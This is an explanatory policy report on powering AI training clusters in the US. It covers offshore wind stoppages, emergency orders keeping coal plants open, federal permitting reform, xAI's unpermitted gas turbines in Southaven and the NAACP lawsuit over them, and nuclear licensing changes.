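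Offshore wind is more dependable than its reputation suggests. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and 12 other states, rates each type of plant by the share of its capacity likely to be available when the grid is closest to running short. Those hours now come mostly in winter, when the wind at sea is strong. For the year beginning in June 2026, PJM rated offshore wind at 69% and efficient gas plants at 74%. At that rating, Dominion's wind farm would count for about 1.8 gigawatts, more than twice as much as a one-gigawatt gas plant.

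On December 22, 2025 the Interior Department suspended work on all five offshore wind farms then under construction, citing classified Defense Department findings about radar interference. Dominion sued the next day over its Virginia project, saying idle ships alone were costing it more than $5 million a day. On January 16, 2026 Jamar Walker, a federal judge in Norfolk, let Dominion resume construction while the case went on. He found the order too broad as applied to the Virginia project, since the security concern was about operating the turbines, not building them. Judges let the other four projects resume within weeks.

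The ships cost Dominion roughly $125 million over the 25-day stoppage. Tariffs have added over $800 million, according to Kutner (2026), in *Trump tariffs added more than $800 million to Dominion Energy’s offshore wind*. The project's total cost rose by nearly $300 million in the summer of 2026 alone. Martucci (2026), in *Dominion offshore wind project cost rises nearly $300M*, attributes this increase to tariffs, grid upgrade costs assigned by PJM and revised expectations for installing turbines.

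Dominion now aims to finish its Virginia offshore wind farm by the end of 2027 instead of in 2026, according to Offshore Engineer's *Dominion Targets End-2027 Completion for Virginia Offshore Wind Farm* (2026). Offshore Engineer's *Dominion Energy Installs 44 Turbines at Virginia Offshore Wind Project* (2026) reports that by early November 2026 Dominion had installed 44 turbines and called the project about 85% complete. That percentage presumably counts the foundations and cables, which went in first. The wind farm is already sending some power to the grid. The new date looks optimistic, because Dominion has averaged fewer than five turbines a month since installing the first in January and would need to average more than nine a month to install the other 132 in time.

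The stop-work order accounts for less than a month of the roughly one-year delay. Until the turbines are up, Dominion has to burn more gas or buy more power from its neighbors to serve the same data centers.

The Interior Department also stopped Revolution Wind, a 704-megawatt project off Rhode Island, in August 2025, when construction was over 80% complete and $4 billion had been invested, according to a senator's statement in Carbon Capture Coalition's *EPW Committee Hearing Summary* (2026). A court blocked the order, partly because the administration had argued the opposite about the same project a few weeks earlier. Canary Media's *A third major US offshore wind farm is now fully operational* reports that all 65 turbines now run at full capacity.

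The government has therefore lost most of these cases, and the wind farms it tried to stop are being finished. The orders may do more damage to projects not yet started. Investors have seen the government halt a nearly finished project twice, and Tiber Creek reports that the administration has turned to paying developers to abandon their plans. Court rulings will not bring back wind farms lost that way, which would have opened in the 2030s.

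### Coal plants and carbon limits

Federal officials are trying to stop coal plants from closing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order a plant to keep running in an emergency. An order that conflicts with environmental rules lasts up to 90 days, and the department can renew it.

In May 2025, the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before it was due to shut. This was the first such order for a coal plant in this period, and the department renewed it each time it ran out, into 2026. By the end of 2025, the department had issued similar orders for coal plants in Washington, Indiana and Colorado. The Colorado unit was broken when its order arrived, so the owners had to repair it even though they had planned to retire it.

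By the end of September 2025, keeping Campbell open had cost its owner, Consumers Energy, about $80 million more than the plant earned. That works out to roughly $160 million a year for each gigawatt, under 2% of the annual revenue from a gigawatt of rented computing power. Federal regulators spread the cost over electricity customers across the northern and central Midwest, whether or not they are near a data center. Michigan's attorney general and several environmental groups sued, arguing that there was no emergency.

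These orders prevent some losses of power supply but add no new supply. They are also a poor basis for planning, because a utility can't promise power to a cluster in 2029 by relying on an order that expires in 90 days. A utility's own decision to postpone a closure, like Duke's at Belews Creek, is much more useful to a data center.

In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency under President Biden set carbon limits requiring new gas plants that run most of the time, and coal plants due to operate past 2038, to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide by 2032. This would have cut the emissions of a gigawatt cluster powered by efficient gas plants from 2.7 million tons a year to about 0.3 million. In June 2025 the agency proposed repealing the limits. In February 2026 it withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The withdrawal was part of a rule on vehicles, but it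 also weakens the legal case for limits on power plants.

No plant has yet had to meet the 2024 limits, so the repeal can't have sped up any cluster already running. But utilities ordering plants now no longer need to budget for capture equipment or a pipeline to carry the carbon dioxide away. Some may still be cautious, because a gas plant ordered in 2026 will probably still be running in the 2050s, and a later administration could write new limits.

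### The SPEED Act and the law that overtook it

Both parties have complained for years that federal reviews take too long. Most of the complaints concern the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The average federal permitting review for an energy project takes 4.5 years, according to a White House figure cited by Joule Post. Lawsuits can add more time. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that opponents had sued over nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that went through the fullest kind of review. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the rest. Some of that gap may exist because opponents sue over projects that were already difficult.

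Bruce Westerman, a Republican, and Jared Golden, a Democrat, introduced the SPEED Act in the House in July 2025. It would have narrowed NEPA reviews to effects closely caused by the project itself and given opponents 150 days to sue. According to a summary from the office of Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, the bill would have made NEPA a purely procedural law.

Democrats objected that faster reviews help only the projects an administration wants to approve, and the administration was revoking permits that wind farms already held. An article reposted by SEEC, a group of House Democrats who work on clean energy, argues that officials could delay a project endlessly without breaking any of the bill's rules. Golden added a clause to stop a president from canceling issued permits, but legal scholars doubted that it would work. According to Legal Planet (2025), a law blog, the clause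 protected little besides the environmental study, so the government could still block a project by taking back its lease.

Conservative Republicans then removed Golden's protection from the SPEED Act on the House floor and excluded offshore wind from the bill's benefits. The main clean power trade group withdrew its support (Solar Power World, 2025). The House passed the bill on December 18, 2025 with 11 Democratic votes. Four days later, Interior suspended the five offshore wind farms. The bill never became law.

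The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a permitting bill written by two Republicans and two Democrats, 62–33 on November 19, 2026. The House passed it 249–176 on December 1, and Trump signed it two days later. Fourteen Democrats voted for it in the Senate (Henderson, 2026, *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House*). *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that most Democrats in both chambers voted no, and that many large environmental groups lobbied against the bill while the renewable energy industry supported it.

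The new law keeps the SPEED Act's 150-day deadline for filing lawsuits, down from as much as six years. A court that finds a flaw in a review can send it back to the agency, but it can no longer cancel the approval because of the flaw, and construction can continue. Only people who raised an issue during the comment period can sue over it. The law also covers transmission lines and who pays for grid upgrades that data centers need.

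The Senate Democrats who negotiated the law insisted that it protect issued permits. Heatmap's *What a President Can and Can't Do Under the Senate Permitting Bill* (2026) explains that a federal agency may no longer rescind or alter a permit it has granted, whether for a fossil fuel project or a clean one. Democratic presidents have also blocked mines and pipelines, so a utility that signs up for 20 years of gas from a new pipeline gains some protection against the next Democratic president.

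The clause may help wind farms less than it appears to. It allows exceptions for public health, public interest, safety and national security, and Heatmap reports that opponents of offshore wind are already preparing a safety argument based on a 2019 shipwreck. The government halted the Virginia project on national security grounds. The new law doesn't rule out another such order, though it would still have to survive in court, which the last one did not. The law also doesn't restore the tax credits.

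The benefit to AI training clusters will be slow and partial, because agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures and many solar farms on private land already need no full federal review.

### Firm power or fast power

Republicans' main argument against wind and solar is that data centers run all night. *Data center boom creates political conundrum for the GOP* (Portuondo, 2025) reports that they want permitting reform chiefly to speed up gas, coal and nuclear plants, and that they say more of this steady power would also hold down prices. Their main evidence is a July 2025 Energy Department study, which projected that plants with 104 gigawatts of capacity would close by 2030 and that developers would add 209 gigawatts, only 22 of them firm. It also projected that hours of power shortage would rise about a hundredfold. Critics replied that the study assumed announced closures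 would go ahead but counted only the new projects closest to completion, which makes a projected shortage almost inevitable.

The clean energy industry has responded with an argument about speed. American Clean Power, a trade group, pointed out in July 2025 that clean sources had made up 93% of the capacity added the year before and 95% of the projects waiting to connect to the grid. The 93% figure is strong evidence because it covers finished plants, but the 95% figure is weak evidence because developers withdraw most of the projects that enter the connection queue.

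Official figures for later years are similar. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, counted 53 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, including about 27 of solar and 15 of batteries. For 2026, developers planned a record 86 gigawatts. The table compares those plans with PJM's ratings for the year beginning in June 2026.

| Source | Planned for 2026 (gigawatts) | PJM rating | Dependable gigawatts |
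|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 11% | 4.8 |
| Batteries (four-hour) | 24.0 | 50% | 12.0 |
| Onshore wind | 11.8 | 41% | 4.8 |
| Natural gas (combined-cycle) | 6.3 | 74% | 4.7 |

The comparison is rough, because PJM's ratings reflect its own winters and the government's wind and gas figures include some plants of other types, but both sides can find support in it. Solar makes up half of the planned capacity but less than a fifth of the dependable total, as Republicans would expect. But gas adds no more dependable capacity than solar does, and batteries add more than twice as much as either. Batteries, the largest source of new dependable capacity, also kept their tax credit and have mostly stayed out of the federal fight. But they only store power, so other sources have to charge them.

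A developer could power a cluster without the grid by putting solar panels and batteries beside it. Installing 3.6 gigawatts of panels would take more than 30 square miles at a typical six acres per megawatt. The batteries needed for one night would equal a fifth of those the country added in 2025. Such a site could open quickly where land is cheap and sunny, but it would probably need gas backup for cloudy days.

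Models of the federal restrictions mostly measure capacity, which exaggerates the effect on reliability. The research firm Energy Innovation projected in 2025 that the budget law would leave the country with 300 gigawatts less capacity, according to Bush. If that were all solar, it would count for only about 33 gigawatts toward reliability at PJM's rating. But at 25% of capacity, those panels would have generated about 660 terawatt-hours a year, enough for more than 80 gigawatt-sized clusters. Gas plants would have to run more to replace that energy, which raises bills even if there are no outages. Rhodium Group, another research firm, estimated the increase at roughly $80 to $190 a year for the average household by 2035.

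The solar industry's own modeling suggests that permits matter too. It projects about 167 gigawatts more solar between 2028 and 2035 under the new permitting law than with continued delays, along with more wind and less new gas (Fischer 2026, *BAAJA Permit Reform*). The result depends heavily on how much delay the industry assumed there would be without the law.

In both projections, most of the loss comes several years from now. A cluster that opens in 2027 will draw on plants that developers began before the deadlines. A cluster planned for 2031 will open just after the last wind and solar farms that qualified for the credit, and its utility will choose among gas plants, batteries, and solar farms that cost buyers about 40% more than they would have with the credit.

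## Gas turbines and air pollution permits

A company that can't wait for its utility to build a power plant can buy gas turbines and generate electricity beside its data center. Gas is the usual fuel for on-site generation because a pipeline supplies it at any hour, the plant needs little land, and small turbines arrive on trailers almost ready to run. Generating on site avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the company still needs an air permit. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, started dozens of turbines without one. The lawsuit that followed will help show how much a builder risks by running turbines without a permit.

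### Turbine types and the wait for them

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins a shaft that drives a generator. Builders choose mainly among three types. Heavy-duty turbines produce up to several hundred megawatts each, and large combined-cycle plants use them. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted jet engines that produce roughly 30 to 60 megawatts and start within minutes. Small industrial turbines produce about 15 to 40 megawatts and are usually the least efficient, but some fit on a trailer.

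All gas turbines produce nitrogen oxides, because the flame is hot enough to combine nitrogen and oxygen from the air. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Burners that mix the fuel with extra air keep the flame cooler and typically hold nitrogen oxides to about 25 parts per million of exhaust. A catalyst in the exhaust can remove about 90% of what is left, using ammonia to turn the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

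The table estimates what a one-gigawatt cluster would emit in a year at 90% use, assuming 25 parts per million without a catalyst and 2.5 with one.

| Turbine type | Heat turned into electricity | Nitrogen oxides without a catalyst (tons) | With a catalyst (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty, combined-cycle | 53% | 2,340 | 230 |
| Aeroderivative | 38% | 3,260 | 330 |
| Small industrial | 33% | 3,750 | 380 |

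A catalyst cuts a turbine's pollution by a factor of ten, while the type of turbine changes it by a factor of 1.6 at most. Large new combined-cycle plants nearly always have catalysts, but rented turbines on trailers often don't.

The small turbines also burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, their electricity costs about 1.6 cents more per kilowatt-hour. That comes to roughly $120 million a year for a gigawatt, or about 1% of what the cluster could earn by renting out its computing power.

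The efficient turbines are hard to get. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large turbines, and buyers who ordered in 2025 commonly faced waits of five years or more, about as long as the wait for a grid connection in the busiest markets. Builders in a hurry have therefore turned to smaller turbines and newer suppliers. In December 2025 the data center developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines, totaling about 1.2 gigawatts, from Boom Supersonic, a company that set out to build passenger jets. SpaceX has invested nearly $3 billion in gas turbines, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*.

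Changes in climate policy do not shorten the backlog of orders at turbine factories, so easier permitting mostly helps companies that already have turbines or can rent them.

### What an air permit requires

The owner of a major source of pollution must get an air permit before building it. The state or county agency issues the permit under a plan that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. For a gas plant, the process is roughly as follows.

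1. The agency adds up what the plant could emit if every unit ran all year, unless the owner accepts a legal limit on running hours or emissions. Where the air meets federal standards, a plant of simple gas turbines is major at 250 tons a year of one pollutant. A large plant that also makes steam, as combined-cycle plants do, is major at 100 tons. Where the air fails the standards, the threshold is 100 tons or less, and only 10 in the smoggiest areas.
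2. A major plant must install the best available control technology, which the agency chooses case by case with cost in mind. For turbines that run day and night this often means a catalyst. In an area that fails the standards, the plant must match the lowest emission rate any similar plant has achieved, and its owner must pay for cuts elsewhere.
3. The owner models how the exhaust will spread, to show that it won't push the local air past the federal standards.
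4. The public gets at least 30 days to comment. The agency then has to decide within a year of receiving a complete application, though preparing the application can take several months more.

A plant below the threshold needs only a simpler permit, which an agency can often issue in a few months, so builders have a reason to add catalysts from the start. At 100 tons a year or more, a plant also needs an operating permit. A plant that could emit 10 tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant, such as formaldehyde, faces further rules.

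Opponents can appeal a permit to a state board or a court. If a plant has no permit, the state or the EPA can sue the owner. People affected by the pollution can also sue after giving 60 days' notice, but normally not if the government is already pursuing the same violation in court. A judge can order the owner to stop and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

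### The first turbines in Memphis

xAI opened its first large cluster, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, before the local utility could supply enough power for it. By April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center had counted 35 turbines at the site in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. None had an air permit. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, held that turbines staying less than 364 days in one place didn't need one.

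In July 2025, about six months after xAI applied, the department approved 15 turbines totaling 247 megawatts. The permit limits them to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, a limit that requires catalysts. xAI had been removing other turbines as grid power arrived. The law center still says the company ran at least 35 turbines there without the permits it needed, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

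### Southaven and Colossus 2

For its second cluster, Colossus 2, xAI put the data center in Memphis and the power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. This moved the decision on the air permit from Shelby County, Tennessee, to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality. In July 2025 the department told xAI that its turbines were exempt from the permit requirement. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. Shelby County had a Democratic mayor and Mississippi had a Republican governor, and agencies in both places let xAI run turbines.

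xAI quickly added turbines in Southaven, going from 18 in the summer of 2025 to at least 27, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts, by the end of the year. By mid-May 2026 it was running 57, by the plaintiffs' count. The total later reached 69, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026).

Earthjustice, the environmental law group representing the plaintiffs, estimates in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year. That is about 63 tons of nitrogen oxides per turbine, so the fourth turbine would have taken the plant past 250 tons. The figures appear to assume that every turbine runs all year, as the permit rules do, so actual emissions may be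 lower. The plaintiffs now allege more than 5,000 tons a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, presumably because there are more turbines.

At the emission rate xAI accepted in Memphis, 495 megawatts of turbines would emit about 175 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. With catalysts, the Southaven plant could have stayed under the 250-ton threshold and might have qualified for the simpler permit, although formaldehyde could still have been a problem.

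In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines at the site, with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. Opponents challenged the permit, and the board upheld it after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). At 90% use the plant would release about 5 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, nearly as much as the Belews Creek coal plant in North Carolina. Federal carbon limits won't block the plant, because the EPA dropped the Biden administration's rules for power plants in September (Lutz and Lawrence, 2026, *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards*).

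The permanent turbines are late, so the state let xAI run some of the temporary ones for another five months. That can keep a turbine running well past the 12-month limit for counting as temporary. Under a July 2026 agreement with the state, the company will remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). It expects the removal to take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*).

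### The NAACP's lawsuit

The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sent the required notice of their intent to sue on February 13, 2026, and sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech 60 days later. They asked the court to declare that the companies broke the Clean Air Act, stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties. In May they also asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines during the case.

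xAI's main defense is that it did what the state told it to do. A commentary that favored the company, Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (2026), described the turbines as a bridge to a grid connection and not as a conventional power plant. xAI also disputes the harm. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) summarizes a brief in which the company pointed out that regulators classify the Memphis area as meeting federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. The company added that its monitoring and modeling show no violations.

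In June the Trump administration's Justice Department filed *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, which asked to join the suit as a plaintiff, on the NAACP's side, and then to have it permanently dismissed. The department argued that enforcing the Clean Air Act is the executive branch's job, and that the data center is a matter of national security because the US military uses Grok, including in its strikes on Iran. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, by lawyers at the firm Beveridge & Diamond, called the theory novel. If courts accepted it, an administration could end any citizen suit that conflicted with its priorities.

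Judge Debra Brown had not ruled on the motion by September, so the government treated her silence as a refusal and appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. That court declined to pause the case, and Brown found the appeal premature, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

On October 19, Brown ruled that the EPA's administrator may join a citizen suit but can't end one over the plaintiffs' objection. She wrote that "Congress intended to allow individuals to sue" even when governments decline to enforce the law. The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department can end the suit, as Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

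On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She decided three things:

- The Clean Air Act gives the plaintiffs the right to sue.
- The turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, and the state's contrary view doesn't bind the court.
- Citizen suits don't take over the president's power to enforce the law, because the plaintiffs sue on their own behalf.

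The ruling on mobile sources removes much of xAI's defense, but Brown has not found that the company broke the law. Neither order imposed a penalty, decided whether to grant the injunction or required xAI to shut down a turbine. The company's reliance on the state's advice could reduce any penalty, since judges must consider good faith when they set one. A company normally can't appeal the denial of a motion to dismiss until the case ends, so the ruling on the injunction is probably the next decision that could affect Colossus 2.

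### Changes to the federal rules

While the lawsuit went on, the EPA was making turbines easier to install. New turbines must meet national emission standards whatever a state requires. In late 2024, the Biden administration proposed standards that would have made catalysts the norm on most medium and large turbines, and estimated that they would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 2,659 tons a year by 2032. The version the Trump administration adopted in January 2026 requires catalysts only on the largest turbines that run most of the time. It is estimated to cut emissions by 296 tons a year, about a sixth of what the first 27 Southaven turbines could emit.

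The January standards lower the cost of a temporary plant by exempting turbines that stay at a site for up to 24 months from the need for a catalyst, however many hours they run. But the EPA made clear in the same rule that such turbines need air permits even when they sit on trailers. Earthjustice has published thermal footage of turbines running in Southaven nearly two weeks later.

The EPA proposed a larger change in May 2026. Under current rules, a company can't pour the foundations for a major source until it has the permit. The proposal would redefine when construction begins, so that a company could build parts that don't pollute, such as foundations and buildings, while it waits. Supporters see no reason to delay work that emits nothing. The NRDC Action Fund, in *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air*, argues that regulators will find it very hard to refuse a permit or demand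 better controls once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a half-finished plant. It also considers the change illegal, because Congress required permits before construction.

The proposal appears to be still pending. *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift* (Jones, 2026) reports that in mid-October some of the EPA's measures for data centers were in effect as guidance and others were only proposals. Even a final version would not have helped xAI in Southaven, because it covers building a plant, not running one. It also would not save much time for a company with a five-year wait for turbines, which can get its permit in the meantime. It would most help a company that has its turbines ready and lacks only a permit, but a court could strike down the rule while that company's plant was half built.

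Guidance that the EPA (2026) issued in July is already in effect and exempts power plants with no connection to the public grid from the Acid Rain Program. The program limits sulfur emissions and requires plants to monitor their exhaust continuously. Gas contains very little sulfur, so the main loss for people living near an off-grid plant is probably the monitoring data.

### Speed against legal risk and health

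xAI gained a lot of time. Its temporary turbines were running more than six months before the state approved the permanent ones, and the permanent ones then arrived late. At the rental rate of $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, 495 megawatts of computing power would earn about $14–16 million a day. If a judge treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation and imposed the maximum penalty, the bill would be about $3.4 million a day. A fine on that scale, which would be unusual, would still leave most of the revenue. Mississippi regulators may also fine the company up to $6.1 million over alleged water permit violations at its Southaven facilities, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). That is less than half a day's revenue.

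An order to switch off the turbines would cost far more. xAI told the Fifth Circuit that Grok "would effectively cease to function", that the company would lose billions of dollars, and that the site also supports Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. xAI has an interest in making the damage sound large, but the claim is plausible because a cluster without power earns nothing. It also becomes much harder for a judge to stop a plant once customers and the military depend on it.

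Most of the people who breathe the exhaust don't benefit from the faster construction. The nearest homes are half a mile from the Southaven plant, and an elementary school is a mile away. Assuming each ton of nitrogen oxides does $20,000 of harm to health and each ton of fine particles does $150,000, the first 27 turbines would do about $60 million of harm a year if they ran constantly. The true figure depends on the weather and how many people live nearby, and could easily be several times higher or lower. The area meets federal standards, but fine particles can do harm below the legal limit.

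Preventing the harm would also cost little compared with what the cluster earns. If catalysts cost $200 for each kilowatt of capacity, fitting them to all 27 turbines would cost about $100 million, or roughly a week of revenue. The more likely reason to leave them out is the time it takes to order and install them. The Memphis permit suggests that doing this properly takes about six months. That delay would cost a company in Southaven's position around $2.5 billion in revenue, which gives it an incentive to start early.

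If Brown's rulings survive, giving in to the temptation becomes riskier. Before the rulings, the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that a win for the plaintiffs would mean a state agency's approval doesn't necessarily protect a company from private lawsuits. A builder would then gain less by choosing a state with a lenient air agency, because residents could sue under the same federal law in any state. If the Justice Department's theory won on appeal, the president's party would matter much more, because the administration could choose whether to end such suits or let them continue.

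The looser federal rules may also reduce public support for builders. Harder (2026), in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*, writes that the EPA's moves in September risked inflaming an already fierce and bipartisan backlash against data centers. Neighbors who think the air agency has stopped protecting them can still bring their objections to the county board.

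## Nuclear power: broad support, slow delivery

Nuclear reactors run day and night without releasing carbon dioxide or the kind of exhaust that led the NAACP to sue over the Southaven turbines. Nuclear power also divides the parties less than any other power source in Gallup's polling. But a training cluster takes one to three years to build, while the two newest US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took more than ten.

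### What the parties agree on

Democrats who support nuclear power mostly do so because of climate change. A one-gigawatt reactor that replaces efficient gas plants avoids about 2.7 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Republicans more often mention steady output, industrial jobs and competition with Russia, which exports the most reactors, and China, which is building the most.

These different reasons lead to the same votes. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up reactor licensing, passed the Senate 88–2 and the House 393–13. One of the two senators who voted against it was Bernie Sanders, who now wants a national moratorium on data centers. When Republicans cut short the wind and solar tax credits in 2025, they kept the credit for reactors that start construction by the end of 2033.

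Nuclear subsidies used to divide the parties more. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, voted against the Biden-era bill that funded the restart of Palisades, a closed nuclear plant in his state. In October 2026 he visited the plant with the energy secretary and called expanding nuclear power a goal of the Trump administration (Arney (2026), *U.S. Energy Secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*). That month the Energy Department offered Constellation, the largest US owner of reactors, a loan of up to $5 billion to upgrade eight plants (Patel (2026), *DOE Offers Constellation Up to $5B Loan*).

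The United States has not settled what to do with its nuclear waste. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent burial site in 1987, but Nevada politicians of both parties fought it, and the Obama administration abandoned it. About 90,000 tons of used fuel now sit at plants around the country. The Trump administration wants companies to reprocess some of it into new fuel, and in June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) proposed a faster licensing path for plants that would do so. Reprocessing can separate plutonium that is usable in weapons, which has concerned Democrats more than Republicans since President Carter gave up commercial reprocessing in 1977.

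Waste is also the legal basis of California's ban on new reactors, which lasts until the federal government approves a permanent way to dispose of used fuel. Other states have dropped their bans, including Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia. Democratic-run Illinois allowed small reactors from 2024 and large ones from 2026. Minnesota still had its ban in 2025. The bans hardly matter for clusters opening this decade, because a state that lifted its ban now could not have a new reactor running before the 2030s.

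### From application to operation

The NRC licenses every commercial reactor. It has five commissioners, at most three of them from one party, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Most developers of new designs now apply for a construction permit and later for an operating license, which lets them start building before they have settled every detail. Vogtle's owners used the alternative, a single license for both. The two-stage process works roughly like this:

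1. **Application.** The developer submits its design, site and safety analysis, often after years of talks with NRC staff. The review clock starts when the NRC accepts the application as complete.
2. **Safety review.** Staff check whether the plant would keep radiation within legal limits, even in an accident. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, gives its own opinion. Under an October 2026 rule, developers can use data from reactors that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has already tested, though they must still prove their own plant safe (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)).
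3. **Environmental review.** This can run alongside the safety review. For Long Mott, a planned 320-megawatt plant in Texas, the NRC used a short assessment instead of a full impact statement and finished in under 12 months, according to POWER, a trade magazine.
4. **Hearings.** Opponents can contest an application. These hearings often took years. A second October rule aims to finish most in about a year, partly by starting them while staff are still reviewing the plant (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)).
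5. **Construction.** The developer builds under NRC inspection. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a proposal to let work on parts that don't affect safety begin as soon as the NRC accepts the application, much like the EPA's plan for gas plants waiting for air permits.
6. **Operating license.** The NRC reviews the finished design, and the owner then loads fuel and raises power in stages.

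The ADVANCE Act cut review fees for developers of advanced reactors and set a 25-month schedule for reviewing proven designs at existing nuclear sites. President Trump went much further with four executive orders in May 2025. One of them, Executive Order 14300, told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The order called for final rules by November 2026, but the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the work to run well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

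Reviews have become faster. The NRC took 14 months to approve a construction permit for a 300-megawatt reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, four months less than scheduled. It approved the permit for TerraPower's Kemmerer plant in Wyoming 22 months after accepting the application. But the trend began before the orders. In November 2024, under Joe Biden, the NRC approved Hermes 2, a Kairos Power demonstration plant, in 10 months. That review took 60% less effort than the one for the plant's near-identical predecessor, so repeating a design seems to help at least as much as a deadline.

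A faster review would also shorten only the smaller part of the wait. Vogtle's owners applied in March 2008, got their license in February 2012 and had the first new reactor in service in July 2023. An 18-month review would have cut about two and a half years from a wait of more than fifteen.

### The regulator's independence

Most of the remaining disagreement between the parties is about who controls the NRC. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Executive Order 14300 called for staff cuts at the agency, although it allowed some offices to grow. The NRC must now also send its rules to the White House for review. The think tank Nuclear Threat Initiative argued in a September 2026 report that Trump's nuclear orders have weakened the agency's independence from politics. Nieh rejected this, telling Murphy that the commission still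 makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it.

Two changes have drawn particular criticism. The first concerns a rule that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing it with fixed thresholds. The limits based on the standard model of radiation risk would stay the same, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). But in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers pointed out that plants could in some cases ask for higher public dose limits. They supported an efficient regulator but asked whether anyone had assessed the combined effect of 27 simultaneous rulemakings.

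The other is a bill to scale down the independent committee that reviews nuclear reactors. Democrats opposed it in July, according to *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (Patteson, 2026).

Review times can't show who is right, because a 14-month review could be careful or careless. For a builder, the more practical concern is how long the new rules will last. A reactor that opens in 2032 will probably need the NRC's approval for repairs and license extensions into the 2080s, and control of the commission will probably shift between the parties during that time. If one party considers the rules unsafe, it has a reason to tighten them when it wins the White House, and an accident would make that far more likely.

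### Buying, restarting or building

Technology companies have signed contracts for all three kinds of nuclear power. The table compares them, with Vogtle as the benchmark for a large new plant.

| Route | Projects (buyer) | Megawatts | Power available | Construction cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running plants | Susquehanna (Amazon); Clinton, Perry and Davis-Besse (Meta) | 5,217 | Already running | None |
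| Upgrades to running plants | Constellation plants (Google) | 890 | In stages | $4.8 billion |
| Restarts | Palisades; Crane (Microsoft); Duane Arnold (Google) | 2,255 | Around the end of 2026 to 2029 | $1.9 billion at Crane |
| Small and advanced reactors | Hermes 2 (Google); Kemmerer; Clinch River | 695 | 2030 or later | $12.5 billion in Ontario |
| Large reactors | Vogtle 3 and 4 | 2,234 | Opened in 2023 and 2024 | $15.7 billion |

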